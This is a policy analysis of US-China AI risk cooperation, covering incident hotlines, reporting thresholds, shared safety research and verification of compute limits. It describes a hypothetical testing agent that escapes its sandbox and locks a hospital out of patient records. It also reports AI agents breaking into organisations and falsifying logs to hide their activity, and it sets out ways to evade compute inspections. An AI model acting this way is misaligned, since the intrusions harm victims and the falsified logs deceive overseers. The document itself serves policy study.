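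A three-tier framework would govern when each side uses the channel and what happens next. Elmgren and Koh do not list the tiers in their preview, but they say they draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange that helps everybody learn, and an incident report as a formal notice to a government body about a particular event. If the tiers follow the same division, the first would be routine exchange, the second a warning, and the third contact while both sides deal with an emergency. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a legal duty.

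They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. An AI version could take its deputy from CAISI.

China's foreign ministry would be the natural counterpart, but it has little technical expertise. Elmgren and Koh would therefore pair it with the Cyberspace Administration or let that agency lead. The Cyberspace Administration assesses models before release and is close to the top leadership, so it could pass a warning to experts without first sending it up the political hierarchy.

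In a separate IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum around the line, with four functions:

1. Agree on definitions and categories, so that a term such as "loss of control" means the same thing in both languages.
2. Exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Set the procedure for notifying the other side of an incident.
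4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

Godek and Elmgren model their proposed channel on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from it that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get something useful from it. They also borrow its structure, with a coordinating group overseeing subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, which the governments would add in phases. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world.

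The maritime agreement has lasted for decades, but it is not a good model for a crisis. China cancelled meetings under the agreement in August 2022 in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Of the four functions, definitions, routine exchanges and reviews could wait that long, but notification could not. That is a good reason for civilians to run notification, even if the wider dialogue includes soldiers.

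### Ruhl's hotline and IST's habit of talking

Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge had proposed a hotline two years earlier, in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). The paper starts with the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet ambassador in Washington depended on a telegraph messenger and could only pray that he wouldn't stop on the way. The superpowers set up a hotline in 1963. In 1971 they signed a further agreement, which covered using the hotline to communicate about nuclear weapons accidents and giving warning of planned missile launches.

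Ruhl wants an AI version of both agreements. The two governments could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they already have. It would cover incidents involving military or civilian systems, including those in third countries. In one of his scenarios, China learns that another state's most advanced AI has begun gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington have minutes to act together.

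He goes further than the IAPS channel by suggesting that each country could also notify the other of major training runs and new military AI systems. These notices would arrive before anything had gone wrong and might prevent a nasty surprise. But they would reveal far more than a warning about an accident, because they would show a rival what the other country was building and when. Neither government has much reason to share that while each thinks it might lose the competition.

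In *Before the first AI crisis*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis, and they put more weight on this than on the incident line itself. They wrote on 25 September, after American officials had announced plans for the line and the two presidents had ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends frequent meetings between technical experts from government agencies, with no bargaining over concessions.

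Regular contact would at least show whether the line works and whether the person at the other end understands the subject. But the history Freeman and McFarland document suggests that contact kept up in calm periods may not continue in a crisis. Beijing has often been willing to negotiate hotlines, which it sees as a way to repair relations, but then unwilling to use them.

IST and IAPS are not entirely independent sources on this question. Steve Kelly of IST and Elmgren of IAPS travelled to China together in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control, a trip they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), written with Mark Beall.

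### A hospital loses its records

Suppose an American company is testing how well its newest agent can break into hospital software. The agent should be working on copies inside a closed network, but an engineer has left an internet connection open. At nine on Saturday evening in California, which is noon on Sunday in China, the agent finds a real hospital in Chengdu that runs the same software. It gets in and locks the staff out of patient records. The hospital postpones operations and sends ambulances elsewhere.

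Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA, the American state broadcaster, nearly the same example of what the two governments would probably focus on. The details are invented but plausible, since Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, and Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

The hospital notices first but sees only an ordinary cyberattack, and the company might not notice for days. On 20 July, a week after an attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If detection takes a week, the speed of the hotline hardly matters. In a more hopeful case, an engineer sees strange traffic and shuts the agent down after an hour.

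The company now has to tell somebody in Washington. CAISI has the right experts, but it is not a regulator and its agreements with companies are voluntary. The company's lawyers may want to wait until they know whether a patient has died. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state emergency office. Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". For most kinds of AI incident, the developer is almost the only one who can see the danger early, and it has the least reason to report it.

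### Does the hospital count?

Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. The short proposal *Incident reporting* sets numerical triggers for when one government would notify the other. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) covers much larger events, and its definition of a catastrophe matches the highest level in China's plan for natural disasters. SB 53 governs reports by companies, but its limits show what a domestic system might miss.

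| Source | What counts | The hospital, if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Unclear; one hospital may not need a large-scale response |
| *Incident reporting* | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | Yes, once the records have been locked for an hour |
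| SB 53's numerical limits, as Gomez and colleagues describe them | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* | At least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage | No |

A low threshold would cover the hospital case but might also overload the line. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, cites a British count of 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day. Most presumably needed no diplomacy, but someone would have to sort them. The commentary also says that the two governments have not settled who decides whether a threat is serious, and that Beijing doesn't want Washington to define the term alone.

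Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria rely less on counting casualties and have precedents in health, finance and aviation. An incident goes through them in order and ends in one of three categories, which are "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information, and "discard".

| Criterion | The hospital case |
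|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes, but only the company knows this at first |
| 2. Is this kind of incident excluded? | No, though existing rules might exclude a military test |
| 3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did its developer lose control? | Arguably yes, since the agent left the test and nobody knew for an hour |
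| 4. Does it share a cause with recent incidents? | Yes, poor isolation during tests |
| 5. Has recognised harm occurred, and is it at least "severe"? | Harm, yes; whether it is severe depends on what happened to the patients |
| 6. Does containing it take more than one country? | Yes, the agent ran in one and the damage is in the other |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Probably not |
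| 8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere? | Yes, other companies run similar tests |

Under the third criterion, the incident goes straight to "escalate" if officials agree that the company lost control, whatever happened to the patients. This suits the hospital case because the company knows within an hour that its agent escaped, while nobody may know for days whether a delayed operation did lasting harm. Gomez and colleagues defend such early triggers for cases in which severe and irreversible harm is likely, time is short, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage.

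If officials decide that the company kept control because it stopped the agent within the hour, severe harm to patients would still lead to "escalate", and anything less to "alert". The fourth criterion could also change the result, since it lets officials judge the hospital break-in together with the summer's others.

The criteria leave room for this argument. Gomez and colleagues applied them to ten cases and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". In one case, an unidentified person's coding agent had publicly targeted a software maintainer who rejected its work. They listed it under loss of control but rated it only "alert". They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. An American official who didn't want to call Beijing could use the same criteria to justify not calling.

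### The message, the reply and the review

A useful message would be short. It would give the time of the incident and the systems affected, state that a private company's test caused it by mistake, confirm that the agent has stopped, and tell the hospital how to unlock its records and which accounts to close. It would also name an engineer whom Chinese experts could contact. Elmgren and Koh want a standard template, based on existing systems for classifying AI incidents, so that nobody has to work out the wording during an incident.

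The proposed channel is not meant for attribution, or establishing who was responsible for an incident. But the most valuable sentence in this message states who was responsible. The rule makes sense if it only stops each country from accusing the other, and a country can still admit that it was responsible.

An overly cautious message could still fail. If lawyers and intelligence officials removed everything sensitive, Beijing might learn only that "an anomalous event" had occurred, which would alarm Chinese officials without helping the hospital.

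When the message arrives, the officer on duty at the Cyberspace Administration may not have permission to answer. As a partial solution, Ruhl has suggested a text line on which an official can confirm receipt without sending a formal reply, an idea Freeman and McFarland take up. Washington would then know that the warning had arrived, without the officer having committed China to anything. The first line between Washington and Moscow also carried text, partly so that each side had time to read carefully. But confirming receipt doesn't get the instructions to Chengdu. If the officer followed procedure by sending the message up to the leadership and waiting for orders, the hospital would remain locked out of its records.

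Sending a message over the hotline may be the fastest part of the process. Suppose the company takes an hour to stop the agent and two more to understand what it did and call CAISI. US officials need three hours to approve a message, and Chinese officials need two to get it to the hospital. Even if the message crosses the Pacific instantly, the staff learn how to recover their records eight hours after losing them. A faster hotline would not shorten that delay, but letting a duty officer send the first warning without approval could save most of the three hours US officials need.

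The review would come weeks later, under the fourth function of Godek and Elmgren's dialogue. Chinese experts would want the agent's logs and probably access to the model. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers already argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and people in Washington can easily take this as pressure to hand over American technology. The company might refuse to share even the logs if it expected the hospital to sue. International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. An AI review could follow the same principle and focus on how the connection came to be open, so other companies could check their own tests.

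If the countries were reversed, Beijing might learn of a Chinese agent in an American hospital sooner than Washington would in the case above, because Chinese rules already require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But Beijing might be less willing to pass the news on. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. A confidential line might carry more information, since these figures cover only public disclosures. Even so, Americans could end up sending most of the warnings, and a voluntary channel has no way to correct that.

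### Reasons to doubt the channel

China may not believe the warning. After the Belgrade bombing, Washington said it had hit the Chinese embassy by mistake because of an outdated map, and Beijing rejected the explanation. An American message about the hospital would sound much the same, but Chinese technicians could test its instructions for unlocking the records. If the instructions worked, that would show that the sender knew what had happened and wanted to repair it, though it wouldn't prove that nobody had ordered the attack. A record of accurate warnings about smaller incidents would help more, which is the best argument for using the line routinely.

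Beijing could also publish the message as proof that American AI is dangerous. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* lists control over narratives among the benefits China sees in hotlines. The two governments could agree to keep messages confidential, but nobody could enforce the promise. Still, the hospital's staff already know about the attack, and Chinese investigators may well trace it to California. Washington would be choosing between admitting the accident early and having China announce it, and an early admission is easier to defend. The case for a warning is weaker when the other side would probably never discover the accident.

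Secrecy is a more serious problem. To explain how the agent got in, Washington might have to reveal a software flaw that its own spies use, or how good American models have become at hacking. The government already guards such information at home. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that whether the channel survives periods of tension will depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information. In the hospital case, they could share what the victim needs, such as the accounts to close, without revealing how the agent found the flaw. In some incidents this will be harder, and officials will be tempted to say nothing.

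In a wider crisis, either government might stop talking. If the agent hit the hospital during a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing might leave the message unanswered to show its anger, as it did with military calls in 2022. Washington might hold the message back for fear of looking weak. Civilian hosts reduce this risk but do not remove it. A message that needs no reply would still reach somebody, and the hospital could use it even if the two governments weren't speaking. Freeman and McFarland also recommend maintaining unofficial contacts, which helped in 2020, when the Pentagon learned of Chinese fears through talks between non-officials.

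Companies may also fail to report in time. Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Gomez and colleagues also see detection asymmetry as an argument for mandatory reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that nobody had yet introduced AI incident reporting on a wide scale. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but would start building the channel anyway because mature systems could take too long to develop. They are probably right that the channel and domestic reporting systems can be built at the same time. Until companies are required to report, though, the channel will mostly carry incidents that a company has chosen to admit or a victim has exposed.

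Asia Society raises what may be the hardest objection to answer, which is that neither side has an agency clearly in charge. CAISI can test models but can't give orders, and in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more authority but were not built to evaluate frontier models. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has few staff for the job. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the police and the security services all have a claim to the role. The foreign ministry can speak to Washington but lacks the rank to direct any of them.

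Asia Society cites as a cautionary example the first official dialogue on AI, which the Biden administration and Beijing held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff ran it, with little of the technical expertise or authority needed to deal with frontier models, and it did not continue after the change of administration.

A warning line needs less authority than a treaty, because a government can send a message about an accident without controlling the release of models. Each government would have to name one office that is open at all hours, require other agencies to report incidents to it, and decide in advance who may send a warning without asking anyone else. The last step is the most difficult, because every agency with secrets to protect will want a veto, and consulting them all would probably delay a weekend warning until Monday.

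## What could the two countries share or verify without helping a rival?

One government can warn the other about an AI accident while revealing little beyond the accident itself. Sharing ways to prevent accidents can reveal more, since some of the knowledge needed to test a model, contain it and make it follow instructions would also help a rival build more powerful AI. Limits on development would require still more openness, because each government would need to see enough of the other's computers to check whether it was complying.

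### Safety research that also adds capability

RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* explains why it is difficult for Washington to help make Chinese AI safer without also making it better at other things. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Depending on who does the rating, those answers can uphold freedom and equality or repeat Communist Party ideology.

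Sharing tests of hacking ability poses a similar problem, because a test that helps a rival spot dangerous models also gives it a way to make them. Testers typically give a model a computer with a known weakness and tell it to break in, and software checks whether it succeeded. Developers can use the same set-up for training, by running the model through it thousands of times and reinforcing whatever worked.

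The link is less direct in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a model to learn how it produces its answers. This research mainly aims to provide evidence that a system is safe enough to use, but in a few cases its discoveries inspired new designs that need less computing power. RAND notes that these designs are no safer but help developers who lack advanced chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls. These cases are evidence against the Center for American Progress's claim that safety research gives no lasting competitive advantage, although they are too few to show how large the advantage is.

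Anthropic faced the same choice with a finished product in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so the company kept it from the public but let selected organisations use it to repair their systems. Brookings recounts that this group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Attackers could also use such a model to find flaws, but Chinese users of the same software still benefit when its makers release a repaired version. Sharing a repair is much safer than sharing the tool that found the flaw, though a skilled attacker can sometimes work out the flaw from the repair.

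The usual precedent for helping a rival stay safe is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. RAND also credits earlier contact between American and Soviet experts for the sharing, and thinks the lack of such contact later hindered sharing with China and Pakistan.

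American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, which could raise the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues, and later Gan, found this kind of risk compensation in their race models. An armed force that trusted its AI more might likewise use it in more dangerous places. The comparison with AI is also limited, because engineers can describe a lock without describing the bomb, whereas many AI safety methods work by changing the model itself.

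Supporters of sharing can reply that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Secrecy therefore keeps most safety methods from a capable rival only until it catches up, which took four months with OpenAI's o1. If a safety method would prevent serious accidents during such a period and adds little capability, a government gains more by sharing it than by keeping it secret.

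RAND favours starting with subjects that involve few technical secrets, such as risk management procedures, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model's behaviour should cause alarm. The United States might learn from China on some of these. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND published its commentary required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience that American officials lacked.

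### Comparing areas of research

The most systematic attempt to separate safer from riskier cooperation is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The 22 authors come mostly from universities and policy institutes in the West, among them RAND, IAPS and Carnegie. They consider four ways in which joint work could backfire:

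- It could advance AI capabilities for everyone, including dangerous ones.
- It could help a rival that is behind to catch up.
- It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It could give a participant an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They then assess four areas of work against these risks. Verification covers methods for checking claims about an AI system or its hardware. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is shared computers and software for research, and evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

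| Area | Advances AI for everyone | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Little, if it checks only claims that both sides already know about | Possibly chip designs, or a data centre's security | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing practice | Little | Little, if they avoid national security subjects | No direct opening, but a country could bend a standard to its own interests |
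| Infrastructure | Possibly, since general research tools have many uses | Possibly, though partners might notice | Only if it builds on sensitive national systems | Misuse of computing power, or a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Indirectly, if developers chase a high score | Yes, if they share ways to draw out a model's full ability | Yes for hacking, no for false or biased answers | Little for a set of questions, more for joint tests on real models |

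Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rank the areas within either pair or advise governments to avoid the harder ones.

Protocols are easy to justify. Verification is a more surprising choice because it carries two serious risks. Its place in the ranking depends on precautions. The countries would check only agreed facts, and they could develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Without those precautions, verification could easily be more dangerous than sharing a test for biased answers. The ranking is therefore most useful as a starting point for examining a particular project.

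It also leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. A protocol may be safe to share because it contains little that the other country doesn't already know. A shared hacking test could be far more valuable and far more dangerous, and a government would need to weigh the benefit against the danger.

Americans and Chinese already write AI papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries. On AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Corporate ties can also advance AI capabilities. In 2015 a Microsoft laboratory in China introduced "deep residual nets", a design that greatly advanced machine learning in general.

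### A testing protocol and a weapons test

Suppose that American and Chinese experts, after the summer's break-ins, write a common protocol for testing AI agents. The protocol requires somebody outside the project to confirm before each test that the test network has no internet connection. Testers must try the model both with and without its safeguards, repeat each task several times and keep logs that the agent cannot alter. If the agent reaches an outside system, they must stop the test and tell the system's owner.

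This does well against all four risks because most of it is ordinary laboratory discipline and none of it reveals how a model works. The danger is too much detail. A good protocol would tell testers to draw out the most a model can do, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. But if the protocol also explained how to do this, it could reveal a way to improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is useful in tests but also raised performance on many tasks. Some developers later built it into their products.

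Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by writing protocols that specify results rather than methods. For example, American and Chinese laboratories would both have to show that an agent couldn't leave its test network, but each could choose its own method. Governments might still fight over the wording. States and companies have often used international standards to favour their own industries, and Chinese firms have sometimes done so in telecommunications, though the researchers regard this as the exception.

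A shared test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon is much harder to justify. Specialists would write its questions about the steps where an amateur is likely to fail, so a reader would learn from the questions which steps the specialists consider difficult, and from the answers how to get past them. A scientist from a state weapons programme might learn from both. A developer who wanted a dangerous model could also use the test score as a target. If the two countries ran the test together on their newest models, each might also need access to the other's systems.

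The two governments could still agree on which kinds of help are dangerous, how many specialists should review the answers and what score should delay a model's release. Each could then write its own secret questions and announce only whether a model had passed.

Experts in the two countries would have to know that their tests were about equally hard. They could find out by running both tests on the same freely downloadable models and comparing the scores. If the American test rated five models as dangerous and the Chinese test rated none as dangerous, the experts would know, without exchanging any test questions, that the tests or the pass marks differed. This would work poorly for abilities that only the newest, unreleased models have.

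A more ambitious option is to run one country's secret test on the other's model inside a secure system that reveals only the result. Bucknall and colleagues report early experiments suggesting that such a system can keep the test data private. Both countries would have to trust the system's hardware and software, so the problem of verification remains.

### What Carnegie, Brookings and RAND would discuss

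In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, one of Bucknall's co-authors, proposed that the two governments begin official talks with how to test models for extreme risks. This is one of the harder areas, but his agenda limits what each side would reveal. Tests in both countries are new and mostly unstandardised, and a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover what it can do. The two sides could discuss, for instance, how to organise a "red team", a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

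Singer thinks neither side should explain the prompts it uses to make models disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. He wants the American government to work closely with AI companies to decide what is safe to say, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

Chan's agenda is broader. Ryan Hass of Brookings interviewed his colleague Kyle Chan for *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* in May 2026. Chan focuses on terrorists, criminal networks and other non-state actors, who could use AI against either country. This is deliberate misuse, but some of the same safeguards would also limit accidents. Besides a hotline, he recommends two measures:

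- Common guidelines, which would not be binding, on the help that frontier models should refuse to give with cyber attacks and with chemical or biological weapons. Otherwise, criminals could simply pick whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".
- A limited exchange of information about attempted misuse. It could include examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, what the users seemed to want and what kind of group they belonged to.

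Chan's second measure is hard to reconcile with Singer's limits. A prompt that got past an American model's safeguards would show Chinese officials how to get past them too. The two governments could reduce this risk by exchanging only prompts that had failed or that the developer had already blocked. They might also disagree about who counts as a malicious user. Under China's model tests, some arguments about human rights already count as a threat to the state, so American companies would have reason to fear that Beijing wanted information about dissidents.

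Common guidelines are less effective for freely downloadable models, which include almost all Chinese ones, because users can remove the safeguards. Brookings calls the security of these models an unsolved technical problem that would suit joint work. It warns against using the talks to make China give up these models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the demand would be hard to defend while Washington encourages such models at home.

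In that Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander propose even narrower talks than Chan does, at least at first. They want experts to exchange ways of finding and reducing a short list of technical risks, without aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. The list includes AI's own unreliability, such as faulty code and invented facts that could lead to disaster in a power grid or another vital system. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, in which each country adopts safeguards it wants anyway, without requiring concessions from the other. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, in which the two countries' leaders announced restraint that each already favoured.

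None of the three proposals would relax US chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer opposes any such deal, and thinks a grand bargain to end AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He says the 2024 talks in Geneva failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted the controls lifted. Asia Society agrees that the right people didn't meet, but it found too little technical expertise in the talks generally, which conflicts with Singer's description of the American delegation.

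Keeping chips out of the talks makes agreement on small matters easier, but it removes the concession that China wants most. That may not matter for parallel safeguards, which each side should want for itself. It matters much more for limits on AI development, since China could reasonably ask why it should accept a limit when it already has fewer chips.

RAND has made a more general case for engagement. Its *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country could manage the misuse of AGI alone, and that cooperation would require deliberate diplomacy. A later RAND paper, *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), argues that preserving the option of future engagement serves American interests and proposes five lines of effort for doing so, according to Society Speaks' summary. A government can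 plan this way without trusting China now. After a serious accident, officials might want cooperation within days, but experts who had never met would have no working relationship to draw on.

### Checking a limit on training

Parallel safeguards need little verification, because each country would keep them whatever the other did. But a country that keeps to a limit on AI development could fall behind if its rival doesn't, so it will want proof that the rival is complying. Brookings quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Any such agreement would need to be based on something outsiders can measure.

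Computing power is the usual candidate for verification. A training run that uses a large number of arithmetic operations needs many chips, a lot of electricity or a long time. Suppose the two governments agree to notify each other before any training run of more than 5 × 10^26 operations, or to ban such runs. Suppose also that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in a well-run training job.

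- One chip would need 5 × 10^26 ÷ 4 × 10^14 = 1.25 × 10^12 seconds.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run would take about 14.5 million chip-days.
- To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 chips.

If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would need about 200 megawatts, roughly the average use of 170,000 American homes. A project of this size leaves evidence in chip orders, electricity contracts, transmission lines and cooling equipment, and some of it is visible in satellite images.

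Inspectors could therefore check a limit in three ways. They could use sales records and serial numbers to work out how many chips a country has and where they should be. Electricity meters would show roughly how many of those chips are running. Inspectors could also visit a site to compare the chips with the records and see whether fast cables connect them, as large training runs require. Each check covers a weakness in the others. For example, a very large electricity bill at a site with few declared chips would be a reason to visit.

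None of this would show directly what the chips were doing. An operator can use the same building to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. Power use offers a clue, since training often continues at a steady rate for weeks while customer demand rises and falls during the day. But an operator could keep power use steady by filling the quiet hours with other work.

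A developer could also make a run much less conspicuous, as the following variations on the example show.

| Change | Chips needed | What happens to the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 for 100 days | One very large site stands out |
| Ten sites share the work | 14,500 at each for 100 days | Each site uses about 20 megawatts and looks ordinary |
| The run lasts five times as long | 29,000 for 500 days | The site is easier to overlook, but the model arrives over a year later |
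| Chips work twice as fast | 72,000 for 100 days | Inspectors must know the type of chip as well as the number |
| Better algorithms need a quarter of the operations | 36,000 for 100 days | The developer stays within the limit and gets an equally capable model |

Spreading the work over ten sites is evasion, and inspectors could look for it by counting all the chips in the country and checking the network links between sites. Better algorithms weaken the limit every year even if nobody cheats, unless the two governments keep lowering it. A lower limit covers more companies and universities, which makes inspection more expensive and more intrusive.

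A count of all the chips would have to be very accurate. If a country had three million AI chips and inspectors located 95% of them, the missing 150,000 would be enough to complete the forbidden run in 100 days. An honest declaration by China would include any chips that Chinese companies had obtained despite American export controls, so Beijing might want a promise that Washington would not use the declaration to punish the buyers.

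Work done after the main training run is even harder to limit. Developers can improve a model with further reinforcement learning, or by giving it more time to reason about each question. A treaty could count further training toward its limit, but extra reasoning happens on the same computers that serve customers. A company could also stay within the limit while using thousands of copies of an existing model to do AI research. If the main worry is that AI will speed up its own development, a limit on training runs would not address much of the danger.

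### Inspection without giving away secrets

Inspectors who count chips may also see a data centre's security measures and the weaknesses in its hardware. Bucknall and colleagues find a partial answer in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed foreign aircraft to photograph their territory. The aircraft could carry only approved sensors of a set resolution, and the host country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. For AI, the two governments could agree on a sealed device that records only how much computing a group of chips has done.

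Building such a device into the chips would mean sharing details of their design. Some proposals partly avoid this problem because they do not depend on the type of chip. Either kind of device would have to withstand physical tampering by the building's owner, who could have months alone with it. Bucknall and colleagues also recommend a second line of defence, such as spot checks on particular chip shipments.

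Several published proposals cover parts of this system, though some parts are closer to use than others. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend chip tracking, and Kreps favours hardware audits. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) examines controls on the chips themselves. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) published tools for checking whether a developer trained a model on the data it declared.

| Method | What it could establish | State of development |
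|---|---|---|
| Shipment records and spot checks | How many chips a country has, and where | The techniques are ordinary accounting and inspection; access is the missing part |
| Monitoring of power use | Whether a large site is running | Meters exist, but they can't identify the work |
| Devices in or beside the chips | How much computing the chips did, and perhaps for what | Bucknall and colleagues call the methods "nascent" |
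| Verifiable audits | Whether a developer's account of its data or test results is true | Published research methods |
| Formal verification | Whether a system will always meet a written specification | "Severely underdeveloped" for language models and complex agents, according to Bucknall and colleagues |

Bucknall and colleagues made these judgements in April 2025. On that evidence, two governments could check roughly where the largest groups of chips are sooner than they could prove what those chips are doing. That would be enough for an agreement to declare large data centres, but not for a ban on particular training runs unless each side accepted a serious chance of missing a violation.

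More recent proposals focus on building the missing tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity for verification together. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a blog post that appears to cover the same programme, combines these proposals with extending America's lead, to gain time for managing risks and strengthen the US negotiating position. The two aims may conflict, because China is less likely to help build a verification system that it expects to lock in its disadvantage.

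Rivals have developed verification methods together before. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not come into force until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 helped by letting American and Soviet scientists measure explosions at each other's test sites and compare their methods.

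Bucknall and colleagues suggest a shared computing cluster for safety research, with verification tools built in, which could play a similar role for AI. Engineers from both countries could try to get around the tools on these machines, which would hold neither side's best models, and fix the weaknesses before an agreement depended on the tools.

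## What have the two governments agreed, and how does it compare with the proposals?

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold official talks on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, their presidents had also agreed that a human should take part in every major military decision. Nothing the two governments have published limits the speed of AI development or lets either country inspect the other's computers.

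### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Occasion | What the two sides agreed about AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Official talks in Geneva | Nothing specific; they exchanged views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | To open a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026, before the summit | Trade consultations in the United States | To set up a way of communicating about AI emergencies |
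| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | To establish an incident channel and hold another exchange by November |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent speaks in New York | Nothing new; he expects the two sides to compare testing methods |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A human should take part in major military decisions, according to Bessent |

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, and no second session followed. The Lima statement was easier to reach because both governments already favoured it, and the United States had adopted the same rule for its nuclear forces in 2022. Each government included the commitment in its written account of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it.

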